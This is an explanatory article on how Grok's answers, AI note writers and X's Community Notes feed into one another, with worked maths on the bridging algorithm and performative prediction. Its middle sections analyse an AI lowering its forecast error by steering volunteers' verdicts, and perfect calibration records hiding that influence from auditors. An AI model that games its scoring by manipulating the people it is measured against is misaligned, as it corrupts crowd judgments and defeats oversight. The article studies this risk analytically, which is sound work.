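# Feedback loops between AI answers and crowdsourced fact-checking

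## Crowd verdicts, AI answers and how they connect

In crowdsourced fact-checking, a platform's users, rather than professional editors, correct false posts. The largest such system is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, other volunteers (the raters) vote on whether each note is helpful, and a public formula determines from the votes which notes everyone sees. X also has a chatbot, Grok, that replies in public when a user asks it about a post. Many of those questions amount to requests for a fact-check.

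Questions put to Grok now help select which posts on X get notes, AI programs write about half of the notes that X displays, and X trains one of those programs on what the volunteers approved. AI therefore draws on crowd verdicts that it has helped to produce. How much those verdicts still count as evidence depends on which connections between the two systems already exist and which are only possible.

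### One post around the loop

Suppose a user posts that burglaries in a city have doubled since the new mayor took office, when police figures show a 10% rise. Another user replies, tags Grok and asks whether the post is true, and Grok answers in the thread a few minutes later. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 exchanges with Grok between March and May 2025 and found a median wait of 2.68 minutes for an answer. Users wanted a claim verified in 17.8% of the exchanges and wanted other information in another 36.6%.

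The question also helps to put the burglary post before AI note writers, the programs that propose notes on X, though the person asking may not know this. These programs fetch posts through a public interface, which sorts them into feeds by how strongly users have signalled that a post is misleading. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, list questions like "@grok is this true?" among those signals. They work on the Community Notes team, so they know the design first-hand but also have an interest in presenting it well.

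One of these programs picks up the post, looks for the police figures and proposes a note that cites them. A volunteer may propose a competing note. The general public sees neither until volunteers have rated them, and a note appears under the post for everyone if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Miller and colleagues, who also document this step, stress that AI may write notes but only the contributors' ratings decide which notes X shows.

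How the crowd's work feeds back into the AI is only partly documented. The note, its votes and its final status form a crowd signal, meaning any record of what volunteers wrote, requested or voted that an AI can read. X has used this signal for training at least once, when it gave a version of Grok called CN Grok extra training on Community Notes data to make it write the kind of notes people had found helpful. Votes on the burglary note could enter the data for a later version. The crowd's votes might also train the Grok that answers questions in threads, but Miller and colleagues do not extend their account to that chatbot.

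Grok could also look up the note. Social Media Today reported that X had further integrated X posts and web search results into Grok's answers, with links to the sources, so Grok may well be able to find a note displayed under a public post. But Bobek and colleagues describe answers that refer to existing notes as something platforms could introduce, and they did not test whether Grok already used them. This evidence makes the step plausible but does not prove it.

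Finally, Grok's answer may influence voters who read it before they rate the note. Bobek and colleagues found that, for 85.7% of posts that ended up with a helpful note, someone had asked Grok before the note became visible, so voters could have read the answer first. But the median Grok reply had 44 views, so most voters on a widely seen post had probably never come across it.

Bobek and colleagues also report that the number of questions users asked Grok about a post did not predict whether users requested a note on it or whether it received a helpful one. They conclude that the two systems ran largely in parallel, which seems to count against the whole loop. However, their data end on 28 May 2025, three months before X admitted the first AI note writer. Until then, questions to Grok could have no effect through the feeds, and could matter only if volunteers noticed them deep in the replies.

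### When the connections appeared

- **January 2021.** Twitter started a pilot called Birdwatch on the 25th, open at first to volunteers in the United States. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the scoring method that came out of it. The company opened the display of notes to the general public in October 2022, and soon afterwards renamed the programme Community Notes.
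- **March 2025.** Grok began to answer users who tagged it in posts and replies, as heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* reported on the 7th.
- **September 2025.** X admitted the first AI note writer on the 2nd.
- **February 2026.** X launched Collaborative Notes on the 5th. When an eligible volunteer requests a note, Grok drafts one and revises it as ratings and suggestions come in. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) quotes Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes, on a further purpose, "continuous learning from community feedback".

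X made a smaller change in March 2026, when it began allowing only paying subscribers, at $8 or $40 a month, to ask Grok questions under posts, according to Hüseynzadə's *The function to ask questions to the aGrok chatbot in X* (2026). GameRevolution's *X Restricts Access To 'Ask Grok' to Premium Users* notes that people who do not pay can still use Grok in a separate tab, but questions asked there are not replies under a post. The public questions that help choose which posts to check therefore come from a narrower group than in 2025.

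Other platforms have followed X with similar features. Meta has one on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, TikTok has one called Footnotes, and YouTube has tested notes on videos.

### Writing, requesting and rating

Contributors can write a note on any post. X says that its teams cannot edit notes and that a note alone does not get a post removed. New contributors rate other people's notes and can write their own only after their ratings have matched the eventual outcomes often enough. Most do little more than rate. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), whose data run to June 2026, counts about 1.4 million people who have written or rated at least one note. In a typical month, around 40,000 people write a note and some 605,000 write or rate one.

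People outside the programme can take part by requesting a note on a post. X's *Request a Community Note* describes the original rules: users need a verified phone number and can make up to five requests a day, and contributors see an alert once a post has enough requests. Users make these requests to draw contributors' attention to a post, and a question to Grok can now partly do the same even if the user doesn't intend it.

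Raters mark a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can tick reasons, such as poor sourcing. The votes give every note one of three statuses. A note with *helpful* status appears under the post for all users, while a note with *not helpful* status has been broadly rejected by raters. All other notes have the status *needs more ratings*, and most notes stay there permanently. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found 87.1% of notes in that state, against 9.4% with helpful status. Notes that need more ratings have either plenty of votes but no agreement, or hardly any votes. A note effectively needs about ten ratings to become helpful, and Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026, 54% of the notes that still needed more ratings had fewer than ten.

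A status can also change after display. Further votes may lower a note's score, and X then stops showing it.

In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) matched posts that had a displayed note with similar posts that had none. They estimated that a note reduced later reposts by 62.0% on average and raised the odds that the author deleted the post by 103%. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Miller and colleagues, estimated a 46% fall in reposts. In the data of Chuai and colleagues, however, notes took 61.4 hours on average to appear, by which time most of the reposting was over.

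Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024) had experts, including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, check a random sample of 205 notes on COVID-19 vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. The experts judged 97% entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% inaccurate, according to ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024). Notes on vaccines can cite a large body of settled evidence, so notes on other subjects, such as a breaking political story, may be less accurate. The sample also dates from the first year after the launch in late 2022, and the data of Chuai and colleagues stop in June 2024. Neither study covers notes that came through the AI interface.

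### The scoring formula

Counting votes is the obvious way to choose notes, and the pilot began that way: a note passed if at least 84% of its raters called it helpful. The trouble is that a note can win such a majority by pleasing one political side, if that side happens to do the voting. Wojcik and colleagues replaced the count with a bridging algorithm, a scoring method that favours notes approved by raters who usually disagree. It treats a helpful vote as 1 and an unhelpful vote as 0, and predicts the vote of each rater on each note like this:

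$$\text{predicted rating} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \times f_n$$

- $\mu$ is the overall mean, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- $i_u$ is the rater intercept. A lenient rater has a high one and a harsh rater a low one.
- $f_u$ is the rater factor, a number that places the rater on a scale of viewpoints.
- $f_n$ is the note factor, which places the note on the same scale. If rater and note have the same sign, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. If the signs differ, it goes down.
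- $i_n$ is the note intercept, the part of the note's approval that neither leniency nor viewpoint explains. This is the helpfulness score.

The system infers the scale from the pattern of votes alone, without anyone entering users' politics. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the plus and minus signs on the scale are arbitrary and do not stand for named camps.

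The program searches for the set of numbers that brings the predicted ratings closest to the real ones. The data are too thin for that instruction to suffice. In the pilot the median note had four ratings, and many different sets of numbers fit four ratings equally well. Wojcik and colleagues therefore add a penalty for large values, a technique called regularisation. The program minimises

$$\sum (r_{un} - \hat{r}_{un})^2 + 0.15\,(i_u^2 + i_n^2 + \mu^2) + 0.03\,(f_u^2 + f_n^2)$$

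where $r_{un}$ is the real vote, $\hat{r}_{un}$ is the predicted one, and the penalties apply to every rater and every note. The two weights matter a good deal. Intercepts cost five times as much as factors, so when viewpoint and quality could both explain a vote, the program prefers viewpoint. Wojcik and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they considered it worse to display a bad note than to miss a good one.

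Under the 2022 values, a note is rated helpful if it scores 0.40 or more and not helpful if it scores −0.08 or less. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues recomputed the scores from X's published votes and code and found that 0.4 was still the threshold for display.

This example uses invented votes on three notes about the burglary post to show what the formula does. Note A calls the post a smear by the mayor's enemies. Note B gives the police figures and a link. Note C is as partisan as A, but only the mayor's supporters have rated it. The example fixes the rater factor at +1 for supporters and −1 for opponents, every rater intercept at zero, and the overall mean at 0.30. The program then fits the two remaining numbers for each note.

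| Note | Helpful votes from supporters | Helpful votes from opponents | Share helpful | Note factor | Helpfulness score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.20 | needs more ratings |
| B | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0 | 0.49 | helpful |
| C | 10 of 10 | no votes | 100% | 0.58 | 0.12 | needs more ratings |

A and B have the same share of helpful votes. For A, the prediction must be near 1 for supporters and near 0 for opponents, so 0.30 + $i_n$ + $f_n$ = 1 and 0.30 + $i_n$ − $f_n$ = 0. Solving these equations gives a note factor ($f_n$) of 0.50 and a score ($i_n$) of 0.20, so most of A's popularity is due to who voted.

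The two sides agree on B, so there is no difference in viewpoint to explain and the factor is zero. Goyal and colleagues write the score as a sum divided by the number of votes plus the penalty. The sum adds up what remains of each vote after subtracting everything the other terms explain. B has eight remainders of 0.70 and two of −0.30, which add up to 5.0. Dividing by 10.15 gives 0.49, just under the plain average of 0.50, and B passes.

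The uneven penalty exists for cases like C. Ten identical votes from one side determine only the sum of $i_n$ and $f_n$, which should be about 0.70. The penalty determines how that sum is divided. It is five times as heavy on intercepts, so it is smallest when the factor, $f_n$, is five times as large as the score, $i_n$. C therefore scores 0.12 despite unanimous approval from one side. Under the old 84% rule, C would have passed and B would have failed.

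The real calculation fits every rater and note at once, in several variants of the model. In the 2022 design it ran twice. After the first pass, the program dropped raters whose early votes had matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, along with authors whose notes had done badly, and then scored the notes again. These filters removed roughly half of the raters. Goyal and colleagues point out that, as a side effect of regularisation, a newcomer's factor starts near zero. The formula therefore treats someone it has almost no data on as politically neutral, and approval from apparently neutral raters counts heavily towards the score.

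### Agreement counts only if raters judge independently

If one of note A's two opponents votes helpful instead, the note's score rises from 0.20 to 0.44 and it goes on display. A single vote has this effect because it comes from the side that was expected to object. No single vote stays this powerful for long in a system with hundreds of thousands of raters, but at any size the bridging algorithm gives great weight to agreement between people who usually disagree.

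Agreement across viewpoints is evidence that a note is sound only if the raters judged it independently. If two raters from opposite sides each wrongly approve a false note one time in ten, and they judge separately, both will be wrong about the same note one time in a hundred. If they instead take their opinion from the same source, and that source is wrong one time in ten, both will be wrong one time in ten. When both raters approve a note, the votes and the resulting score are the same in either case.

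The reasoning goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, whose eighteenth-century jury theorem shows that a group of independent and reasonably competent judges becomes more reliable as it grows. Goyal and colleagues write that the theorem's assumptions, including independence, "rarely hold in practice", especially on political subjects. Researchers at the Tow Center, a journalism institute at Columbia University, documented a clear violation of independence in CJR's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes*. A note on a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy reached helpful status within about three hours. The account that had posted the story then asked its Telegram channel's more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and about a day later the note had lost its status. The researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and one other.

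The designers of Birdwatch also considered that raters might copy each other's votes. Raters had a motive to do so because the program dropped those who disagreed with the outcome too often. Wojcik and colleagues therefore judged a rater's reliability only on votes that were among the first five on a note and were cast within 48 hours of its creation. X published the voting data after a 48-hour delay, so raters could not look up how others had voted during that time.

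Neither this precaution nor the formula does much to correct for a source that both sides consult. If an outside influence raises or lowers one side's votes, the note factor can absorb much of the change. If it moves both sides' votes in the same direction, the formula can only attribute the change to the note intercept, which is the helpfulness score. The mayor's supporters and opponents can both read Grok's answer under the burglary post, and it is usually there hours before the first vote.

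## What theory says about predictions that change their own outcome

If voters read Grok's answer before they rate a note, the answer may help produce the votes that later appear to confirm it. Oskar Morgenstern raised a similar problem in economics in 1928, when he argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people who act on a forecast can falsify it. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani used fixed-point theorems to prove that some forecasts can remain accurate after people react to them. Perdomo (2025) recounts this debate in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* and notes that these proofs did not show how to find such a forecast.

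Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the question into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if publishing or using it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that news can work in a similar way, since a report can change opinion on its subject. Although the theory cannot measure how strongly answer bots influence raters, it describes what follows from a given strength of influence, and how that influence could give an AI a perfect accuracy record.

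### A forecast that more than doubles approval

Suppose an AI publishes a probability $p$ that volunteers will approve a note, and volunteers then approve a share $h$ of such notes, where

$$h = 0.3 + 0.6p$$

The numbers are invented. Answer bots rarely state a probability of approval, so $p$ stands for how strongly an answer supports what the note claims. Without the AI, the approval share would be 0.30. The factor 0.6 is the response strength, meaning that approval rises by six percentage points when $p$ rises by ten.

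The developer first trains the AI on votes from before its launch, and it learns to predict 0.30. Publishing that forecast raises the true share to 0.48, so the forecast is now too low, and the developer retrains the AI on the new votes. The AI then predicts 0.48, which raises the share to 0.588. Further retraining raises both numbers in ever smaller steps until they reach 0.75. At that point the AI is perfectly calibrated, because volunteers approve exactly 75% of the notes to which it gives a 75% chance of approval. An auditor who compared forecasts with votes would find nothing wrong, although the AI has raised approval to two and a half times its original level.

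Perdomo and colleagues describe such situations with a *distribution map*, $D(\theta)$. Given a model with settings $\theta$, the map returns the data that people produce once that model is in use. In the example the model is the single number $p$, and the map returns verdicts of which a share $0.3 + 0.6p$ are approvals. A model's *performative risk* is its average error on the data that it brings about itself:

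$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here $Z$ is one data point, such as the verdict on one note, and $\ell$ is the loss, or penalty for error. The problem is difficult because $\theta$ appears twice, so a change to the model changes both its forecasts and the outcomes it forecasts.

A model can therefore be good in two senses. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that this model produces. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data it would itself produce. In the example, 0.75 is the stable point, so retraining leaves it unchanged, but it is not optimal.

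### Why retraining settles

The central theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives conditions under which repeated retraining must arrive at a stable point. It uses three quantities.

- **Sensitivity** ($\varepsilon$) limits how far the data can move when the model moves by one unit. The measure of distance between two sets of data is the earth mover's distance, the least work it takes to reshape one distribution into the other. For yes-or-no verdicts this is simply the difference between the two shares, so in the example $\varepsilon$ equals the response strength, 0.6.
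- **Strong convexity** ($\gamma$) is a minimum on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. If the curve is nearly flat at the bottom, a small change in the data can send the best forecast a long way. Squared error has $\gamma = 2$.
- **Smoothness** ($\beta$) is a maximum on how fast the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. Squared error has $\beta = 2$.

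Retraining converges to a single stable point if the response strength $\varepsilon$ is below $\gamma/\beta$. For squared error, $\gamma/\beta = 1$, so the condition becomes $\varepsilon < 1$.

The proof compares two models that lie some distance apart. By sensitivity, the data they produce differ by at most $\varepsilon$ times that distance. By smoothness, this difference in data changes the slope of the average loss by at most $\beta\varepsilon$ times the distance. By strong convexity, a change in slope moves the lowest point by at most that change divided by $\gamma$. If $G$ stands for one round of retraining, then

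$$\|G(\theta) - G(\theta')\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta - \theta'\|$$

When the factor is below 1, every round brings any two models closer together, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that they all converge to the same point. Two developers who start from 0.30 and 0.90 in the example get 0.48 and 0.84 after one round, so the gap shrinks from 0.60 to 0.36.

How quickly the forecast settles also depends on response strength. Starting from 0.30, the forecast comes within one percentage point of 0.75 after eight rounds. With a response strength of 0.95 and the same initial distance, it would take 75 rounds. According to *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), response strength also determines whether an AI can state valid margins of uncertainty once retraining has settled.

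Every condition is necessary. Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample with a linear loss, which is not strongly convex. The best forecast is then always at one end of the scale or the other, and retraining can jump between the two ends forever, however weak the reaction to the forecast.

### Learning and steering

An approved note costs the AI $(1-p)^2$ in squared error and a rejected one costs it $p^2$. The expected error is therefore

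$$h(1-p)^2 + (1-h)p^2 = 0.3 - 0.2p^2$$

This falls all the way up to $p = 1$.

| Stated probability | True share approved | Miss | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.282 |
| 0.48 | 0.588 | 0.108 | 0.254 |
| 0.588 | 0.653 | 0.065 | 0.231 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

An AI that states 1 is overconfident by ten percentage points, yet its error is little more than half that of the calibrated AI. The error has two parts, $(h-p)^2$ and $h(1-h)$. The first measures how far the forecast misses the true share. The second measures how unpredictable the verdicts are, and it shrinks as approval approaches 100%. Stating 1 makes the crowd more nearly unanimous, which reduces the second part by more than the overconfidence adds to the first. This is steering, in which the AI lowers its error by changing the outcome instead of learning about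 it.

Ordinary retraining does not reward a forecast for changing votes, because it compares all candidates on one fixed set of votes. But suppose the developer runs two versions with separate groups of users and keeps the one with the lower error. Each version is then scored on votes it may have changed, and the version that forecasts 1 beats the calibrated one, even if nobody intended this.

The temptation is small when the crowd hardly reacts, because the stable and optimal points are then close together. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L$ limits how much the loss can change with the outcome. In the worked example this limit is 0.6, and the actual distance is 0.25. If the response strength were only 0.05, the limit would be 0.05, and the two points would be about 0.316 and 0.306. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo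 and Zrnic, 2021) emphasises that the points can be far apart when the response is stronger. It identifies conditions under which the performative risk is convex, so that a developer can search for the optimum directly. In the example, the risk is convex only up to a response strength of 0.5. Above that it is concave, and the optimum lies at one of the extremes.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure of such influence in *Performative Power* (2022). A firm's performative power is the largest average change in people's data that it could cause by choosing from a given set of actions. In the example, an AI that has so far stayed silent could raise approval from 0.30 to at most 0.90, so its power is 0.60. A firm with little power cannot do better than ordinary learning from the data it observes. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) adds that researchers can use the measure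 before a change, to see what a platform could cause, or afterwards, to quantify what it did. Competition can reduce this power, even to zero when two firms offer perfect substitutes. That result hardly applies to Grok, because a chatbot outside X is a poor substitute for an answer inside the thread.

#### Why honest-forecast incentives fail

The standard way to obtain honest forecasts is a proper scoring rule, a reward formula under which forecasters do best by reporting exactly what they believe. Squared error and the logarithmic loss used to train language models both yield such rules. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this guarantee fails once the report influences the outcome.

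The example shows the reason at 0.75, where a slight exaggeration adds only a tiny calibration penalty because the penalty is the square of the miss. The gain from a more predictable crowd is proportional to the exaggeration itself, so when the exaggeration is small, the gain exceeds the penalty. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for responses drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, a calibrated report strictly between 0 and 1 almost never gets the best score.

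They also give an upper limit on the error, meaning the gap between the best-scoring report and the true probability. For a yes-or-no question under the squared-error rule, the limit is the response strength times the report's distance from one half. In the example, the limit is 0.30 and the actual error is 0.10. Their simulations show that the worst-case error reaches the limit for response strengths up to 0.5. At 0.5, the AI can improve its score by misstating the probability by as much as 25 percentage points.

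A better scoring rule could solve the problem for two outcomes if there is a known limit on how strongly the outcome responds to the prediction. Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that make the error arbitrarily small in this case, but the stakes under these rules vary exponentially along the probability scale, so an AI trained with one might forecast well near two thirds and badly near one half. For three outcomes, they prove that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the prediction's influence is weak, the remaining error grows at least in proportion to that influence. A Community Note can have three statuses, so an AI that forecasts a note's status faces the harder case.

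Competition between forecasters is another possible remedy. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) studies zero-sum competition between forecasters when a decision-maker chooses between actions based on their forecasts about each. To apply the idea to the worked example, suppose two AIs publish forecasts, the crowd responds to their average, and each AI's reward is its rival's error minus its own. A more predictable crowd then helps both AIs equally, so it raises neither one's reward. If one AI states 0.75, the other does best by also stating 0.75, and would lose 0.025 by stating 1. This removes the incentive to steer the crowd, but approval is still 0.75 instead of 0.30.

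#### Is steering a fault?

Researchers disagree, mostly because they have different uses for predictions in mind. Perdomo argues that a good predictor of social outcomes has to influence them, since we predict illness in order to prevent it. To show how little calibration alone guarantees, he describes a crowd whose true share lies one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. An AI that alternates at random between 50% and very slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated. It also has the largest error possible in this setting, about 0.25, because it forecasts practically the same share for everything. Forecasting 0 or 1 would reduce the error to 0.01. Perdomo also proves that a developer can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however the outcome depends on them, so calibration is easy to achieve and weak evidence of quality.

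Oesterheld and colleagues instead treat calibrated reports as the standard of honesty, because a reader can rely on them. Their view fits fact-checking better. A hospital wants its forecast to change what happens to the patient, but a platform that asks volunteers for a verdict wants to know what they would conclude from the evidence. An AI that improves its score by influencing their verdicts destroys that information. Calibration alone does not protect it, as the rise from 0.30 to 0.75 shows.

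### Crowds that push back and crowds that tip

Some volunteers may distrust the AI and vote against it. If the share who approve is $h = 1.1 - 1.2p$ when the AI forecasts $p$, a forecast of 0.5 would be stable, but retraining moves any other forecast away from it. Starting from 0.6, the forecasts run 0.38, 0.644, 0.327, 0.707, and each swing is 20% wider than the one before. At the ninth retraining the formula would put approval below zero. If approval is limited to the range 0 to 1, the AI then alternates between forecasting certain rejection and certain approval, and is wrong every time.

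For a single number, one can find the stable point without retraining by solving $p = 1.1 - 1.2p$ by hand. But an AI gives verdicts on many notes, and its verdict on one may affect votes on others. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding a stable point becomes abruptly harder once $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ passes 1. Finding even an approximately stable point is then as hard in general as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game with many players, a problem with no known efficient method. This holds even for squared error and straight-line responses. The paper also proves, without assuming any unproved conjecture, that the number of retraining rounds required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

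Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, get around this by accepting a looser kind of solution. The developer keeps all past versions of the AI and picks one at random for each forecast. This mixture counts as stable if no single version would have had a lower average error on the votes that the mixture produced. A *no-regret* method is one whose average error, over time, comes to match or beat that of the best fixed forecast chosen in hindsight. Farina and Perdomo prove that every no-regret method leads to a stable mixture, without assuming anything about how people react.

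For squared error, it is enough to retrain on all votes since launch instead of only the latest batch. With the contrarian crowd, this gives forecasts of 0.6, 0.38, 0.512 and 0.503, which approach 0.5. Developers who keep their old data may therefore avoid large swings without intending to. However, Farina and Perdomo stress that a stable solution need not be good, and in the worst cases it has the highest possible performative risk.

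Swings would at least attract attention. A crowd that tips would not. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run, where readers withdraw their money if the forecast frightens them. Their formula serves equally well for the approval of a note:

$$h = p - 1.5\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

The curve is S-shaped. Weak support from the AI changes little, support in the middle range moves many votes, and near the top there is hardly anyone left to persuade. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all come true exactly, but retraining moves away from 0.6 after the slightest disturbance, so in practice the forecast settles at 0.1 or 0.9. Over successive rounds, an AI that first states 0.5 falls to 0.1, while one that first states 0.7 rises to 0.9.

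The same kind of note thus ends with 10% or 90% approval, depending on the AI's first verdict. In both cases the AI is perfectly calibrated and has an expected squared error of 0.09, so its accuracy record doesn't show that the crowd could have reached the opposite result. Someone would have to vary the verdict deliberately to find that out.

### Crowds with memory

The basic theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. But volunteers may have read hundreds of earlier answers and formed habits from them. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) extended the convergence results to such cases. In its main example, as Farina and Perdomo describe it, each round's data blend the previous round's data with the reaction to the current model.

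If the new reaction has a weight of one quarter, approval in the original example rises from 0.30 to 0.345, 0.386 and 0.422 over three rounds. It still approaches 0.75, but the remaining distance shrinks by only 10% a round instead of 40%. Memory can also stop approval from swinging. With the same weight and a starting share of 0.6, approval in the contrarian crowd settles smoothly at 0.5.

A trial that changes the AI's verdict for a single round would underestimate response strength. It would show approval moving by 0.15 per unit, a quarter of the full 0.6, and the platform might conclude that the AI's influence is minor before most of it has appeared.

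Crowds also change for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an election or a war. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) combines both kinds of change in one framework. The stable point then moves, and retraining may or may not keep up with it. Farina and Perdomo extend their guarantee to any dependence on past models, but the extended guarantee is only that no fixed forecast would have done better on average over the whole period.

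### What survives retraining

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, takes a more hopeful view of the loop. He splits the outcome into a "stable signal", which does not depend on the model, and a part proportional to the prediction. The worked example has this form, with a signal of 0.3 and a response strength of 0.6. Retraining ends at the signal divided by one minus the response strength, or $0.3/0.4 = 0.75$.

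The loop can therefore preserve the order of the notes while distorting every number. Three notes that volunteers would approve 10%, 20% and 30% of the time without AI end up at 25%, 50% and 75%. Someone who wants only the best note can still pick it out. But Community Notes uses a fixed threshold, which does not adjust when all the approval rates rise. With a threshold of 40%, two of the three notes now pass, whereas none would have passed without AI.

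The order of the notes is sure to hold only if volunteers respond equally strongly to the AI on every subject. Suppose the signal is 0.3 and the response strength 0.2 on a familiar topic, and 0.2 and 0.6 on an obscure one. The notes settle at 0.375 and 0.50, so the one that volunteers themselves thought worse ends up ranked higher. I think unequal responses are likely the norm in fact-checking, since people have most reason to rely on an AI where they know least.

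Hardt also shows how to estimate the response strength from the retraining record. In the example, the forecasts were 0.30, 0.48 and 0.588. Dividing the second step, 0.108, by the first, 0.18, gives a response strength of 0.6, which can then be used to recover the signal of 0.3. The method needs no experiment, but the signal must stay constant between steps. If notes had improved enough to add 0.05 to approval between the two steps, the same calculation would give 0.88.

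When the response strength is 1 or more, plain retraining diverges. With $h = 0.1 + 1.2p$, a forecast that starts at 0.1 reaches certainty within a few rounds. Hardt prevents this with regularisation, the penalty on large values that the note-scoring formula also uses. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the forecast settles at 0.33 while the true share is 0.50, so the AI is stable but no longer calibrated. Oesterheld and colleagues reject such penalties because they reward false reports even when the crowd ignores the AI. Anagnostides and colleagues object that a strong enough penalty may eliminate the meaningful stable points. Hardt defends the penalty on the grounds that the order, and often the original stable point, can be calculated afterwards, which helps the developer but still leaves users with the uncorrected verdict.

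The same reasoning applies to language models that train partly on their own output. If half of each round's training text comes from people and half from the previous version of the model, the model's distance from human writing halves every round and falls below 1% of its initial size after seven rounds. If the developer instead keeps all the old text and adds equal parts human and model text each round, the distance shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, and the same reduction takes about 10,000 rounds. Both results require human text that the model has not influenced, which volunteers who consult Grok before they write do not provide.

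### What the models leave out

Most of this theory deals with a single AI, but raters on X may see Grok's answer in the thread, a note by an AI writer and a second opinion from another chatbot. If two AIs each have a response strength of 0.6 and their effects add up, the total is 1.2. Approval then rises to 100%, whereas with either AI alone it would have settled at 75%. Farina and Perdomo's guarantee covers several AIs, provided each learns by a no-regret method from its own data. It applies to the stability of the mixture and doesn't address whether the AIs repeat each other's mistakes.

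The models also largely leave out participation. They describe what share of people approve, not how many take part, so they cannot represent volunteers who give up because an AI has already answered. Hardt's results allow the mix of notes under review to change in any way, as long as no kind of note disappears from the data. If volunteers stopped rating notes on a subject, his formulas would have no data for it.

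Those who remain may be unrepresentative too. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses predictions that affect a sample of people, the wider population, or both. In the worst case, the sample fulfils the prediction while the population does the opposite. A developer who studied only regular Grok users could see the AI's verdicts confirmed while other voters were turning against them. Rodemann and colleagues also prove a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

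For fact-checking, the most serious omission in all these models is whether a note is true. They score the AI on how well it predicts an outcome, here approval, so its loss is the same whether the approved notes are right or wrong. At a response strength of 0.6, an AI that minimises its error by steering would state a prediction of 1 for any note that more than 20% of volunteers would approve unaided. Approval of a plausible but false note would then rise from 25% to 85%.

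Even without steering, approval can become weaker evidence that a note is true. Suppose that half of all notes are true, and that unaided volunteers approve 30% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. Three quarters of approved notes are then true. If an AI can tell true notes from false ones, its forecasts of the chance of approval settle at 0.75 for true notes and 0.25 for false ones, and the share of approved notes that are true stays the same. If it cannot tell them apart, its forecasts settle at 0.50 for both. Volunteers then approve 60% of the true notes and 40% of the false ones, so only 60% of approved notes are true. Both AIs are perfectly calibrated, so their calibration records would not show which one a platform had.

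## What AI answers take from the crowd

The loop closes only if what volunteers write and how they vote affect the AI's answers. Two incidents from 2025 suggest that Grok has relied on Community Notes, but there is no known count of how often it does so, so the strength of this link is still unknown. Researchers have better figures for Wikipedia and Reddit, where volunteers also write the content.

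### How volunteers' work reaches an answer

Crowdsourced fact-checks can reach Grok's answers most quickly through a search of X itself. According to X's help page, Grok can decide for each question whether to search public posts and the web. *X Search*, a guide for outside developers from Grok's developer, xAI, lists four functions: searching by keyword, searching by meaning, searching for users, and fetching a post with its replies. The guide, last updated in October 2026, doesn't mention Community Notes, so it is unclear whether a fetched post includes its note. Grok can still see notes in screenshots, because users post them and developers can let Grok view the images it finds. The bot that replies in threads may also have different tools from the ones xAI offers developers.

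Grok and its competitors also search the web. They turn the question into search queries, fetch and rank pages, and use a language model to write an answer from the top-ranked ones. Volunteers wrote many of those pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Wikipedia was the most cited site, with 15.2% of the citations to the top 25 sites, while social media, including Reddit and YouTube, had 8.8%. Wikipedia's share of all citations is lower because the four products also cited many other sites, each only rarely.

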